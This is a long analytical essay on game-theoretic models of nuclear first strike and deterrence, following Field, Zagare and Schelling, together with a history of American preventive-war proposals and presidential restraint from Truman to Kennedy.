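In these games, moving first means only that the other player sees the choice before responding. A surprise attack may also destroy the weapons the enemy would have used to respond. Field assumes "some possibility" of this, while Zagare's basic retaliation game assumes none. A single number, the probability that the attack destroys those weapons, can represent the difference.

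Let *d* be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, and suppose that a victim retaliates whenever it can. Read the ranks in the prisoner's dilemma as quantities: victory is worth 4, peace 3, war 2 and defeat 1. A government that attacks a waiting enemy wins with probability *d* and is otherwise at war, so it can expect

4*d* + 2(1 − *d*) = 2 + 2*d*.

If it waits and the enemy attacks, it loses with probability *d* and otherwise fights, which gives it 2 − *d*. Its payoffs are:

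| | Enemy waits | Enemy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 3 | 2 − *d* |
| **Attack** | 2 + 2*d* | 2 |

At *d* = 1 this is Field's prisoner's dilemma, and at *d* = 0 it is Zagare's game with certain retaliation. Attacking a waiting enemy is better than waiting if 2 + 2*d* is more than 3, so attack is dominant when *d* is above ½. If *d* is smaller but not zero, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side should do whatever it expects the other to do. The chance of disarming the enemy therefore has to be better than even to make attack dominant.

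That threshold comes from treating the step from peace to war as no bigger than the step from victory to peace. Suppose instead that war is worth −20 and defeat −25. The ranking is the same as before, but attacking a waiting enemy now pays only if

4*d* − 20(1 − *d*) > 3,

so *d* must be above 23/24, or about 96 per cent. With a 60 per cent chance of disarming the enemy, an adviser using the first set of numbers would recommend attack. An adviser using the second would expect −5.6 from attacking and 3 from waiting. They agree on the game and on the ranking of every outcome, and disagree only about how bad a nuclear war would be.

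Zagare calls it a caricature of self-regarding behaviour to say that such a player's only defensible policy was an immediate attack. The −20 supports him, because a government needs no kindness towards Russians to put a very low value on a war that would destroy its own cities. He also notes that neither side may have wanted to upset the existing order. A government that values peace above victory has no reason to attack an enemy that is going to wait, whatever the value of *d*.

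Fear of an attack lowers the threshold. Let *a* be the chance that the enemy is about to strike, and let *d* be 40 per cent, too low to justify attacking an enemy that is certain to wait. For a government that values war at 2 and defeat at 1, attack becomes the better choice when *a* is above one third. For a second government that values war at −20 and defeat at −25, *a* has to be above 87 per cent. The second government has to be much surer that the enemy is about to strike, because it loses so much if it attacks and is wrong.

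No one knew the true value of *d*. Even in 1961, when the Soviet missile force was at its weakest, Kaysen thought the Soviets could probably retaliate with a few weapons, which puts the chance of a completely disarming strike below one half. However, a few surviving weapons would do less harm than a full-scale war, so a more realistic model would need several levels of retaliation, each with its own payoff and probability.

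The value of *d* also affects how to describe the long period in which nobody used nuclear weapons. In his autobiography for the Nobel committee, Thomas Schelling suggested that non-use was a focal point, an outcome that players settle on because it stands out. Field objects that focal points help players choose between several equilibria, and that a prisoner's dilemma has only one. His objection holds if *d* is above the threshold. Below it, mutual waiting and mutual attack are both equilibria, so Schelling's description fits.

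### Whether a victim would fire back

Weapons that survive an attack don't deter anyone if their owner won't use them. Field imagines an American submarine commander after a Soviet attack has destroyed New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. He has sixteen missiles and an order to fire them at Soviet cities, which would kill thirty million people within half an hour. Firing them won't bring back the American cities, and there will be no later round in which a reputation for retaliating might help. Field argues that a rational, self-interested commander would not fire, and that a rational attacker would know this and attack.

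Zagare replies that this contradicts the prisoner's dilemma, in which a victim prefers war to defeat and so retaliates. A victim that prefers to give in is playing chicken, where attack isn't dominant. Field could answer that Zagare's game wrongly gives the same payoff to a war in which both sides strike at once and one in which a ruined country fires back. Whether retaliation is pointless would then depend on what was left to save. Firing at the enemy's remaining missiles might protect the cities still standing, but Field's commander can fire only at the enemy's cities, which might lead the enemy to destroy more of the victim's.

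An attacker would also need to be very sure that Field was right. Suppose the victim's weapons are certain to survive, but it retaliates only with probability *s*. If war is worth −20, attacking is worth 4(1 − *s*) − 20*s*, or 4 − 24*s*, which is more than the 3 from waiting only if *s* is below 1/24. A 5 per cent chance that someone fires back out of anger, duty or habit is enough to make waiting better. Field says in a footnote that he is not advising anyone to attack, and that a rational player would do so only if it believed its opponent would not retaliate.

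This also weakens Field's argument that mutual deterrence requires each side to believe that it alone is rational, and that they cannot both be right. Each side needs only a small doubt about the other's rationality, and both can reasonably have one. A small doubt about the opponent can similarly sustain cooperation in the model of Kreps and his colleagues.

Schelling gave another reason for doubt, which is that governments do not fully control what they do. In a crisis, a decision may depend on who is in the room, which studies are ready and what authority has been delegated. Messages may be wrong, and people may panic. A threat can therefore be frightening even if no calm leader would choose to carry it out.

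Thomas Schelling thought governments could use a risk of war that neither side completely controls. He described brinkmanship as deliberately creating such a risk, and compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery rather than to the sharp edge of a cliff. Someone who goes further down the slope puts pressure on an opponent roped to him without having to decide to jump. Because the tactic depends on imperfect control, it can also start the war.

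### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The same book contains a formal argument for restraint. Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is about to, and so on. Schelling wanted to know whether this reasoning could lead two rational players to fight.

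In Schelling's main example, each side gets 1 if both wait and 0 if both attack. A lone attacker gets ½ and its victim gets −½. This is a stag hunt, and Schelling assumes that two rational players will both wait if they both see that mutual waiting is the best possible outcome.

He then adds a chance *P* that a government attacks when it shouldn't, whether through madness, a mistake or motives that its enemy has misread. Write *h* for the lone attacker's payoff and −*h* for the victim's. Against an enemy that means to wait, attacking is worth *h*(1 − *P*), because it gains nothing if the enemy attacks too. Waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *hP*. Waiting is better when

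*P* < 1 − *h*.

If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace (*h* = ½), restraint can hold as long as the chance of an irrational attack is no more than 50 per cent. If it is worth 0.9 times as much, that limit falls to 10 per cent.

In the model, the two sides' fears do not build on each other gradually. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, both choose to wait and the danger does not grow. If the chance is 80 per cent for each, both attack. If only one side's chance is high enough to provoke an attack, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks as well. An adviser therefore cannot justify a strike just by adding layers of what each side thinks the other thinks, because the initial danger has to be large enough.

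A government can sometimes protect itself by giving up its own ability to surprise the enemy. If the enemy has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally and *h* is ½, the government expects 0.2 from attacking and 0.1 from waiting, so it attacks. The enemy can work this out too, so both attack and get 0. If the government visibly could not achieve surprise, it would expect 0 from attacking, so it would wait. The enemy would no longer need to attack in self-defence, and the government would get 0.1 instead of 0.

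Schelling did find a spiral when he added warning systems to his model. A side that requires less evidence before responding to a suspected attack is less likely to miss a real one, but more likely to launch because of a false alarm. That added risk usually gives the other side a reason to require less evidence too, so the danger grows even though both sides are acting rationally.

Both sides are worse off in the resulting balance than if they agreed to be less jumpy. If their basic chances of attacking are equal and they must have identical systems, their best agreement is to have no warning systems. Schelling doubted that anyone could enforce such a bargain, since a system's sensitivity depends partly on instructions the other side can't see. He suggested that the richer side might instead pay to improve the other's system so it gave fewer false alarms.

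### Weapons that can wait

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, focused on whether nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, credit him and his colleagues with the distinction between first-strike and second-strike capability. A country with enough bombers to destroy its enemy may still fail to deter an attack if the enemy can destroy those bombers on the ground, so deterrence depends on how many would survive.

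Wohlstetter's practical case for a second-strike force bears directly on *d*. According to Field, Wohlstetter and others questioned from the early 1950s whether American bombers would survive a Soviet surprise attack, and the Air Force argued over whether to shelter them, disperse them or buy more. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, dismissed the worry because he was confident that secret flights over the Soviet Union would give him enough warning to get his aircraft into the air. But depending on early warning makes false alarms more dangerous, because commanders may have to act before they can be sure the warning is real.

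Wohlstetter also rejected preventive war outright. In 1963 he described both "Destroy the Russians or they'll destroy us" and "Disarm or face world annihilation" as "counsels of desperation". He thought nobody knew enough about the future of weapons or politics to justify such drastic action. His criticism applies to the simple calculation for attacking first, which depends on such forecasts.

Schelling, who cited Wohlstetter's work on the vulnerability of bombers, argued that the balance between two nuclear powers is stable only if neither can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Two hundred bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as two thousand with a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

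Larger forces can therefore be safer than small ones. Suppose that a country needs a hundred missiles left after an attack in order to deter one, and that each of the attacker's missiles has an even chance of destroying its target. If the attacker fires everything at once, it needs about this many missiles:

| Defender's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
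| 200 | 1/2 | 200 |
| 400 | 3/4 | 800 |
| 800 | 7/8 | 2,400 |

If each side had 200 missiles, either could become dangerous by secretly building a few more, whereas at 800 each it would need three times as many as its enemy. Schelling called this picture greatly simplified and did not offer it as a general case for an arms race, but he concluded that indiscriminate disarmament could make war more likely.

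Schelling also concluded that weapons able to find and destroy enemy missiles encourage both sides to strike early, whereas inaccurate weapons that can only kill people give their owner no reason to go first. He compared the balance of terror to an exchange of hostages, in which each side holds the other's population. He wrote that the United States should perhaps welcome Soviet missile submarines, provided they were hard to find. The Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines in case the Soviets discovered such a method, while hoping that none existed.

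Von Neumann's supposed advice and Schelling and Wohlstetter's both assume a selfish government facing a dangerous enemy. In Field's version of von Neumann's advice, the government treats both sides' vulnerability as fixed and attacks. Schelling and Wohlstetter wanted the government to spend money on changing the game, by reducing *d* until neither side had much to gain from attacking. Their approach, unlike a first strike, can succeed only if the enemy also remains able to retaliate.

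### What the theorists doubted

Some of the sharpest criticism of strategic game theory came from people who had built the subject. Oskar Morgenstern, von Neumann's co-author, reviewed Schelling's book in 1961. According to Zagare, Morgenstern judged its prescriptions "dangerous should they have an influence on policy". Zagare has in mind the tactics for winning at chicken, such as making it impossible for oneself to back down, which lead to a crash if both sides use them.

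Anatol Rapoport, another leading game theorist, made a broader objection in his review of the book that year, which Field quotes. Rapoport held that no rational argument can lead two players in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate unless they are moved by something like trust, solidarity or a determination to do right. He complained that strategists readily advised taking a calculated risk based on bluff or intimidation but had no vocabulary for one based on trust.

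Rapoport wrote of players who cannot communicate, but Field points out that letting them talk makes no formal difference unless they can make binding promises. Promises did, however, make a large difference to the American students in the economics experiment. Rapoport's complaint also fits the prisoner's dilemma much better than the stag hunt. If *d* is low, a government that trusts the other to wait has a selfish reason to wait too, and a strategist can include that trust in the calculation as a forecast.

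Schelling reviewed Rapoport's *Strategy and Conscience* harshly in 1964. Field thinks he was angry that Rapoport had treated all strategists alike. Yet Schelling had already conceded much of Rapoport's point. He wrote that when players have both common and conflicting interests, nobody can work out by pure analysis even how they ought to play. The players have to understand each other's hints, and whether they can has to be tested by experiment, because it can't be deduced any more than one can deduce that a particular joke is funny.

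One of his examples was Flood's hundred-round experiment, in which misunderstandings over how to share the winnings cost both players money. Two governments face a similar problem, with far more to lose, when they try to signal restraint by where they place their bombers.

Zagare instead concludes from the theory's failures that choosing the game that fits Washington and Moscow is a job for someone who studies international conflict. There are seventy-eight distinct games in which two players each have two choices and rank the four outcomes without ties. Game theory can show what follows from each of them, but not which one fits the two countries. He says neither von Neumann nor Schelling had any special expertise in making that choice.

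Schelling's hopes for applying the theory had faded by 1980, when he wrote a new preface to his book. The response to the book that had pleased him most came from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had later served as a British defence minister. Strachey told him that the book had taught him that a conflict could be non-zero-sum, an idea Schelling had not realised needed explaining. Strachey had known that enemies might have common interests, but had thought of those interests as separate from the conflict.

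## How presidents answered proposals for preventive war

Harry Truman faced the argument for attacking first long before Schelling published his case for restraint. The officers and officials who made it relied on their experience of the Second World War and their reading of Soviet aims. None of them offered formal advice, meaning a recommendation derived from an explicit model of choices, payoffs and probabilities. Carl Kaysen came closer to formal advice in 1961, under John F. Kennedy.

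| Date | Proposal | Kind of advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1947 | A board on atomic tests wants the country ready to strike before an enemy can do serious damage | Military and scientific judgement | It never becomes policy |
| 1950 | Some Americans want war with the Soviet Union in the near future | Political and military judgement | The National Security Council rejects it in NSC-68 |
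| August 1950 | Navy Secretary Francis Matthews is willing to start a war to bring about peace | Political judgement | The administration disavows his speech |
| Late summer 1950 | General Orvil Anderson offers to destroy the Soviet atomic bases | Military judgement | The Air Force suspends him |
| 1961 | Kaysen works out an attack on Soviet missiles | Analysis with casualty estimates | Kennedy does not attack |

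### A request to redefine aggression

The first of these proposals grew out of Operation Crossroads, the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, headed the board that evaluated the tests, which included several generals and admirals. As Gentile recounts, the board reported in December 1947 that atomic bombs, used together with biological and chemical weapons, could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface". An enemy with such weapons could attack by surprise. The board concluded that only offensive measures would generally work as a defence, and that the United States had to be ready to take them before an enemy could do it significant damage. It wanted Americans to revise their traditional definition of an act of aggression.

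This wording could cover both a preemptive attack on bombers about to take off and a preventive attack on a country that might build bombers later. Some of those involved clearly had preventive attack in mind. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who worked on the evaluation, wrote a classified memo to the Navy's General Board strongly advocating a preventive war fought heavily with nuclear weapons. General Albert Wedemeyer, another member, warned the National War College in January 1947 that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could use them to inflict a catastrophic defeat without warning.

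The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed that the president should consider the change. Before sending the report to the White House, they put brackets around the paragraphs on striking first and wrote in a cover letter that this was a political decision for the president. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, added a letter about possible legislation. It would redefine aggression and "incipient attack" and make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent or hinder an atomic attack. Gentile thinks Forrestal chose the word "retaliation", which normally means a response to an attack, to avoid fully endorsing preventive war.

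Preventive war never became official policy. Gentile attributes this to the American ideal of not striking first and to questions that advocates had not settled, such as whether Soviet threats to defeat capitalism, or mere possession of a bomb, would justify war. In his memoirs, Truman called it foolish to think that war could stop war: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." But he wrote this years later, and Gentile argues that Truman, like others, read the later policy of deterrence back into a period when military planners thought mainly about how to win. The memoirs are therefore better evidence of his later beliefs than of how he judged the report in 1947.

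Truman's decisions about the weapons are firmer evidence. In September 1948 the National Security Council approved NSC-30, a paper on atomic warfare. Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, explains that it required the armed forces to plan for using atomic weapons in a war but left the decision to the president, who would make no announcement in advance. Truman therefore kept complete discretion, whereas Forrestal's idea would have legally obliged the president to strike in certain circumstances.

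Truman also made it hard for anyone else to start an atomic war. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the weapons and would hand them over only on his order. He refused to tell military planners exactly how many weapons there were, and some of their plans listed far more targets than the country had bombs. The United States had about 100 bombs at the end of 1948, and a crew of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. A surprise attack that year would have required long preparation and might still have left much of Soviet industry standing.

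Truman would not start a war, but he might use atomic weapons first if an enemy started one. He told advisers that he prayed he would never have to give the order but would give it if necessary. Njolstad describes the policy as "possible first-use" in response to a major Soviet attack, including one with conventional weapons.

### The case against war in NSC-68

The first Soviet test in 1949 made people more anxious about how much time was left. In April 1950 General Kenney (1950) wrote to Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, that Russia might have as many as 300 atomic bombs by the middle of 1952. He admitted the probable number could be much lower, but thought it too risky to plan for anything less than what was possible. He recalled that the United States had underestimated Japanese air and naval strength before the Second World War and had suffered for it.

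Kenney's rule of treating every possible threat as real makes sense for deciding how many air defences to buy, since overestimating the enemy wastes some money. It is a poor rule for deciding whether to attack, because a government that follows it may start a war to destroy bombs that do not exist.

The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy from the same year, treats preventive war as one of four options, alongside continuing existing policies, withdrawing into the Western Hemisphere and quickly building up the strength of the United States and its allies. According to the review, supporters of war argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and held back its armies only because an all-out attack did not yet suit it, so the United States should behave as a country at war. They also argued that democracies might be unable to mobilise against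 Soviet expansion except in the crisis of an actual war.

The council called the second argument powerful in light of history, but thought the reasons against war so strong that the free world had to prove the argument wrong. It argued first that the United States could go on the offensive only with atomic weapons. The council estimated that these could deal the Soviet Union a powerful blow but would not make it surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most or all of Europe and Asia. A long war would follow, in which Western Europe would lose its free institutions and much of its capacity to recover. The Harmon Report of 1949 had also expressed doubt that bombing would break Soviet resistance.

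The council also objected on moral grounds. It expected Americans to support the war once it began, but wrote that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Many would doubt that the war was just or that their government had honestly tried every way to reach a settlement. Even more people abroad would have these doubts, especially in Western Europe after a Soviet occupation, because the occupiers would have killed the most articulate opponents of communism. The United States would then have to build a stable international order with people who blamed it for the war.

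Part of this objection is about consequences, such as hostile allies and a demoralised public. An adviser could in principle put a number on that harm and subtract it from the value of victory. The council instead described these considerations as "no less weighty because they are imponderable" and held that they ruled out an attack. By contrast, the estimates of losses in the simple calculation leave out whatever an analyst cannot count, which has the same effect as giving it a value of zero.

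The council rejected preventive war but accepted preemptive attack, only if the United States was demonstrably responding to a blow that was "on its way or about to be delivered". In that case, American forces should try to strike before the Soviet attack arrived, because landing the first blow mattered more with modern weapons.

The council thought the Soviet Union was gaining militarily and would, for some time, sign agreements only if it expected to benefit from breaking them. It feared a disastrous situation by 1954 if existing programmes continued. It therefore accepted much of the case for preventive war, but not that an attack would work or that the United States was bound to lose its military advantage.

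The council's figures for 1949 show why it thought the decline was reversible. The Soviet Union had about $65 billion of available resources and spent 14 per cent, or roughly $9 billion, on its military. The United States had a gross national product of $255 billion and spent 6 per cent, or about $15 billion. With investment included, and foreign aid in the American case, the totals were 40 per cent of Soviet resources and 22 per cent of American ones. In an emergency, the Soviet Union could raise its total to about half of its resources, or $32.5 billion. The United States could raise its total to at least half, or more than $127 billion, nearly four times as much.

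The council warned that the Soviet Union got considerably more fighting value for each dollar. Even so, the difference is large enough to matter for the bargaining models of preventive war. In those models the declining state cannot stop its decline, but the United States could, by raising taxes and spending the money on its forces. The council recommended this so that the dangerous date would be "pushed into the future", giving the Soviet system time to change.

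The council also noted that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority as a threat to force Moscow into acceptable agreements. That ruled out an ultimatum of the kind William Laurence had proposed in 1948. The council warned that if the United States withdrew and the Soviet Union took over most of Europe and Asia, many Americans might come to favour a surprise attack out of desperation, though it doubted that the Soviet Union would wait to be attacked.

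Truman formally approved NSC-68 in the autumn of 1950, about a week before he ordered another large increase in the production of bomb material. By then two members of his defence establishment had publicly argued for preventive war.

### Matthews and Anderson

On 25 August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews spoke at the 150th anniversary of the Boston naval shipyard, to a crowd that TIME put at 100,000. Matthews was an Omaha lawyer and prominent Catholic layman who had taken office in 1949. According to Pace's *What Are We Waiting For*, he reminded his listeners that the American revolutionaries had started a war with Britain and become "aggressors for freedom". He said Americans should now be ready to become "aggressors for peace" and to pay any price for it, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

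Matthews argued from history and principle. In these passages he did not make the main military argument for attacking soon, that the United States had only a few years left in which it could win. He wanted the country to prepare to resist any attack and then announce its willingness to start a war. The announcement would give up surprise, so his proposal was closer to a threat meant to change Soviet behaviour than to a plan for a sudden strike.

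The State Department disavowed the speech at once. A spokesman said the department had not cleared it, although the Defense Department had, according to the National Guardian (1950), a partisan weekly that compared the speaker's slogan to Nazi propaganda. Two days after the speech, the diplomat Philip Jessup said in a broadcast that dropping atomic bombs on Moscow "is not the American way of doing things".

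Hearne (1950), in *Aggressors for Peace*, a confidential report from Washington to the Irish government, gives a more practical reason for the haste. Taken literally, the speech treated war as an instrument of national policy, and Soviet propagandists would use it to show that American leaders were determined to attack Russia. The timing was also very bad, because the United States was fighting in Korea on behalf of the United Nations and in the name of resisting aggression.

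Hearne knew Matthews and looked for a milder interpretation, that he might have meant the United States should declare war on Russia if Moscow drew American troops into battle on many distant fronts at once. Hearne did not think such a war would be preventive. He added that many people in the Pentagon believed Russia had been at war with the West since as early as 1944, and therefore regarded a war to stop it as defensive. This was the first of the two arguments the National Security Council had recorded. People who accepted it could favour an attack while sincerely denying that they wanted a preventive war.

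Matthews kept his post for the time being. TIME's *The Administration* reports that the speech angered Truman and that he later nominated Matthews as ambassador to Ireland. Matthews had told Hearne at a dinner some weeks before the speech that the embassy in Dublin was his great ambition, so the nomination may not have been the punishment it looks like. Hearne had also heard, about two months earlier, that Admiral William Leahy had asked Truman to find Matthews a diplomatic post for the good of the Navy.

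Orvil Anderson was punished more severely. He had run the Air War College since 1947 and, according to TIME's *Armed Forces*, lectured its officers for three or four hours at a time on the advisability of an atomic attack on Russia. Soon after the Boston speech, a reporter from the *Montgomery Advertiser* asked whether he would say the same on the record, and he did. He said he could destroy Russia's "five A-bomb nests" within a week if ordered to, and that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation.

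Anderson also said he did not advocate preventive war, only "the shedding of illusions". The Soviet leaders had said they meant to destroy the United States, so in his view the war had begun. That view followed from his earlier, very broad definition of an act of war.

Anderson later admitted that he had made up the figure of five sites. If he did not know how many there were, he had no sound basis for promising to destroy them all in a week, and the case for a disarming attack depends on destroying them all. One surviving base might have been enough for an atomic attack on an American or allied city.

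Vandenberg suspended Anderson, ordered an investigation, and said the Air Force was "primarily an instrument for peace". According to Gentile, he did so because Anderson had openly challenged the official policy of containing the Soviet Union and had frightened the public. The Air Force then sent Anderson to Wichita Falls, Texas, to command a wing that trained mechanics and other ground crew, a post that TIME noted had nothing to do with global strategy.

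TIME also observed that Anderson had said in public what many fighting men said in private. His lectures had been well known, but the Air Force stopped them only after a newspaper interview. The suspension therefore shows that the Air Force would not allow a general to campaign for preventive war, but it is much weaker evidence of what his colleagues thought of the idea. Bernard Brodie, the RAND strategist, wrote to him shortly afterwards that the affair had put Anderson's view before the nation more forcefully than would otherwise have been possible.

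Pace writes that many Americans favoured preventive war in 1950 and 1951 because they thought atomic bombs would ensure victory and could not see why their government hesitated. They often had little idea of what the bombs did, how hard they were to deliver or how few there were. Edwin Hopkins of New York sent Matthews the words of a marching song called "What Are We Waiting For".

### Truman's public answer

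Truman spoke to the country about Korea on 1 September 1950, a week after the Boston speech. He ended with eight statements of American aims (White House, 1950). In the seventh, he said the United States did not believe in aggressive or preventive war, which he called "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States".

Truman's reason in the broadcast concerned the kind of country the United States was. He did not tell his listeners that an attack would fail, that the Red Army would overrun Western Europe or that the country had too few bombs. He could hardly have said so in a speech that Moscow would study, so these military reasons may still have mattered to him. The National Security Council, writing for officials, had put them first.

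Like Churchill and Russell, Truman drew a lesson from the 1930s. He told his audience that appeasing dictators was the sure road to world war, but he concluded that free nations should resist aggression where it took place rather than attack first. Fifty-three of the 59 United Nations members had backed the response in Korea, and 30 had promised concrete help. An American attack on the Soviet Union would have put that support at risk.

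He also told Americans what the alternative would require. The armed forces would grow from about one and a half million people to nearly three million and stay large for a long time. Factories would have to switch from civilian goods to weapons, and the government would need to hold down prices. He argued that free peoples could discourage the communist powers from new aggression if they were strong and united. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, he ruled out both appeasement and preventive war.

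Njolstad estimates that the build-up that followed took the stockpile from about 100 bombs at the end of 1948 to more than 1,000 at the end of 1952, some of them roughly ten times as powerful as the earlier ones. The advocates of preventive war had been right that the American monopoly would end, but the United States could do far more damage to the Soviet Union in 1952 than during the monopoly. The United States was also more vulnerable, since the Soviet Union now had bombs too.

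After the Soviet test, American planners gave their bombers a new first task, codenamed Bravo, to destroy the forces that could deliver Soviet atomic weapons. Bombers can do this best while the enemy's aircraft are still on the ground. The mission therefore gave commanders a strong reason to want an early order to attack once a war seemed close, though it did not require a preventive war.

### Eisenhower and the freedom to strike first

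Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953. That September he sent questions about Soviet hydrogen bombs to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who replied on the 17th in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities* (Strauss, 1953). Soviet hydrogen bombs strengthened the case for preventive war, because waiting might mean a far more destructive war later, but they also strengthened the case against it, because attacking would be more dangerous if any of the bombs survived.

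Field writes that Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered a preventive war or a preemptive nuclear strike, but that neither would approve an unprovoked surprise attack on the Soviet Union. They differed over what might count as provocation. Neither was enthusiastic about using nuclear weapons first, but Eisenhower would do so if Soviet-led forces attacked, or were about to attack, Western Europe with conventional weapons.

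In early 1954 Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would rely mainly on its capacity to retaliate instantly, "by means and at places of our own choosing". This policy became known as massive retaliation. Truman had reserved the bomb for a massive assault on the United States or its major allies. Under Eisenhower the enemy still had to act first, but Njolstad explains that even a limited communist attack could now lead to a devastating nuclear response if Washington judged that American security was at stake.

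At a meeting on 8 December 1954, Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that the United States had to be free to use atomic weapons on its own decision if its forces were under threat. According to the White House (1954) memorandum, Eisenhower agreed that, if American troops were to remain in Europe, the country "must and will retain the freedom so to initiate use of these weapons".

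This decision concerned danger to troops already stationed in Europe, not the long-term growth of Soviet power, so it was not a decision for preventive war. It also meant that allied governments would have no veto. But it required only a threat to American forces, not an attack on them. A president who believed reports that Soviet bombers were preparing to take off could have given the order, and if the reports were wrong, he would have started the war.

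The Truman and Eisenhower administrations both rejected preventive war but left room for preemption and first strike, so their policy depended heavily on intelligence about whether an attack was imminent. Commanders who expected to lose their bombers on the ground had an interest in concluding early that one was. Field often groups preventive war, preemption and first strike together as one side of the debate in Washington, which makes the administrations' distinction easy to miss.

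### Berlin and Cuba

Field reports that the advocates of attack lost the argument again during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Military conditions in 1961 were unusually favourable to them because the Soviet Union had so few working intercontinental missiles. If any president was going to accept the argument for striking while the United States was ahead, he was likely to do so then.

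Kaysen estimated that five to thirteen million Americans would die, whereas Matthews and Anderson had given no estimate. If a later war would kill 50 million people, the invented figure used in the earlier calculation, his range means that a government would attack once the chance of that war passed a threshold between 10 and 26 per cent. A government that thought the chance was 20 per cent would attack if it believed Kaysen's lower figure and wait if it believed his higher one. A full recommendation would also have needed estimates of the deaths in a later war, the chance of that war and the chance that an attack would end the danger.

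Kaysen's estimates are still the closest thing to formal advice in these cases. Anderson had promised to break up the Soviet bomb force in a week and had said nothing in his interview about American losses. A president who read Kaysen's estimates could see that even a well-planned attack on a weak Soviet missile force might lead to the deaths of millions of Americans.

Kennedy's choice in October 1962 was different because an American attack could begin with the Soviet missiles in Cuba instead of the Soviet Union itself. Destroying them before they were ready for use would have been preventive in the strict sense. It would also have been far smaller than the war Matthews or Anderson had in mind, but the Soviet Union might have retaliated elsewhere, such as in Berlin. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which gave Moscow time to back down and left him free to attack later.

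## Norms, weakness or fear as explanations of restraint

Kennedy's choice of a blockade in 1962, like the earlier refusals to attack the Soviet Union, has several possible explanations. Presidents may have thought it wrong to start a nuclear war. They may have thought that the United States would not win, or that its losses would be too great even if it did. They may also have doubted that the Soviet Union would start a war. One president could hold all of these views. But each view implies something different about what he would have done with more bombs or a weaker enemy, so the dates of the refusals help to tell them apart.

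### What each explanation predicts

A norm of restraint is a shared belief that some acts, such as an unprovoked nuclear attack, are wrong whatever their expected payoff. Scholars have proposed two norms that might explain the refusals. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, calls deterrence a "wrong or incomplete" explanation of why nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and argues that a taboo on the weapons themselves is part of the answer. Silverstone (2007), in *Preventive War and American Democracy*, describes a norm against starting an unprovoked war, which he thinks Americans shared for several decades after the Second World War.

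A president who dropped atomic bombs on a Soviet army advancing through Germany would have broken the nuclear taboo but not the norm against preventive war. An unprovoked conventional bombing of Soviet atomic laboratories would have broken only the norm against preventive war. A surprise atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have broken both.

If presidents held back because the United States was too weak to win, they should have become more willing to attack as its arsenal grew. If they feared for Western Europe, more bombs would have made little difference while the Soviet army could still overrun it. Fear of retaliation against American cities should have been slight in the late 1940s and strong by the 1960s. Presidents who thought preventive war was wrong should have refused it whatever the military balance.

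The nuclear taboo took time to develop, so it probably restrained presidents less in the early years. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, writes that some American decision-makers once thought nuclear weapons could plausibly be used on the battlefield in a limited war, and that such use later became practically unthinkable. She attributes the change partly to a worldwide grassroots movement against the weapons. By her account, the taboo was still forming when the proposals for preventive war reached Truman and Eisenhower.

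| Years | American position | What advisers proposed | Explanations that fit the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1950 | Few bombs, and a Soviet army able to take Western Europe | A duty to strike first; war in the near future | Weakness, fear for Europe, doubt that war was coming, the norm against preventive war |
| 1953–1954 | More than 1,000 bombs | An ultimatum; a deliberately provoked war | Fear for Europe, doubt that war was coming, growing fear of retaliation, the norm against preventive war |
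| 1961 | Ten times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union | A raid on Soviet bombers and missiles if fighting over Berlin went badly | Fear for Europe, fear of retaliation, both norms |

### Too few bombs

The United States had the only atomic bombs until August 1949, but its atomic force was weak in the late 1940s. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, writes that demobilisation had cut Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force, to half strength by 1947, with only 22 aircraft able to carry an atomic bomb. That year's war plan, Broiler, called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities, including seven on Moscow. Its planners did not know the size of the stockpile and assumed at least a hundred bombs, but in June 1948 the country had barely fifty.

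The bombers lacked the range to reach some targets and return, so Air Force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would fly one-way missions. Crews might also have failed to find their targets, because the United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949 and got much of its information by interviewing German, Austrian and Japanese veterans who had fought the Soviets. In 1948 Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, openly doubted that unescorted bombers could get through Soviet defences and hit targets whose exact positions nobody knew. He was competing with the Air Force for money, but Battle thinks he was close to the truth.

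The Joint Chiefs accepted the Harmon Report's finding of May 1949 that atomic bombing alone would not bring victory. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, they built this finding into Offtackle, the emergency war plan they approved that December and kept for two years. Under Offtackle, bombing would not stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The Western allies would give up most of the continent, hold Britain and North Africa, and eventually fight their way back as they had in 1944. A president who started a preventive war in 1950 would therefore have started another world war and lost Western Europe early in it.

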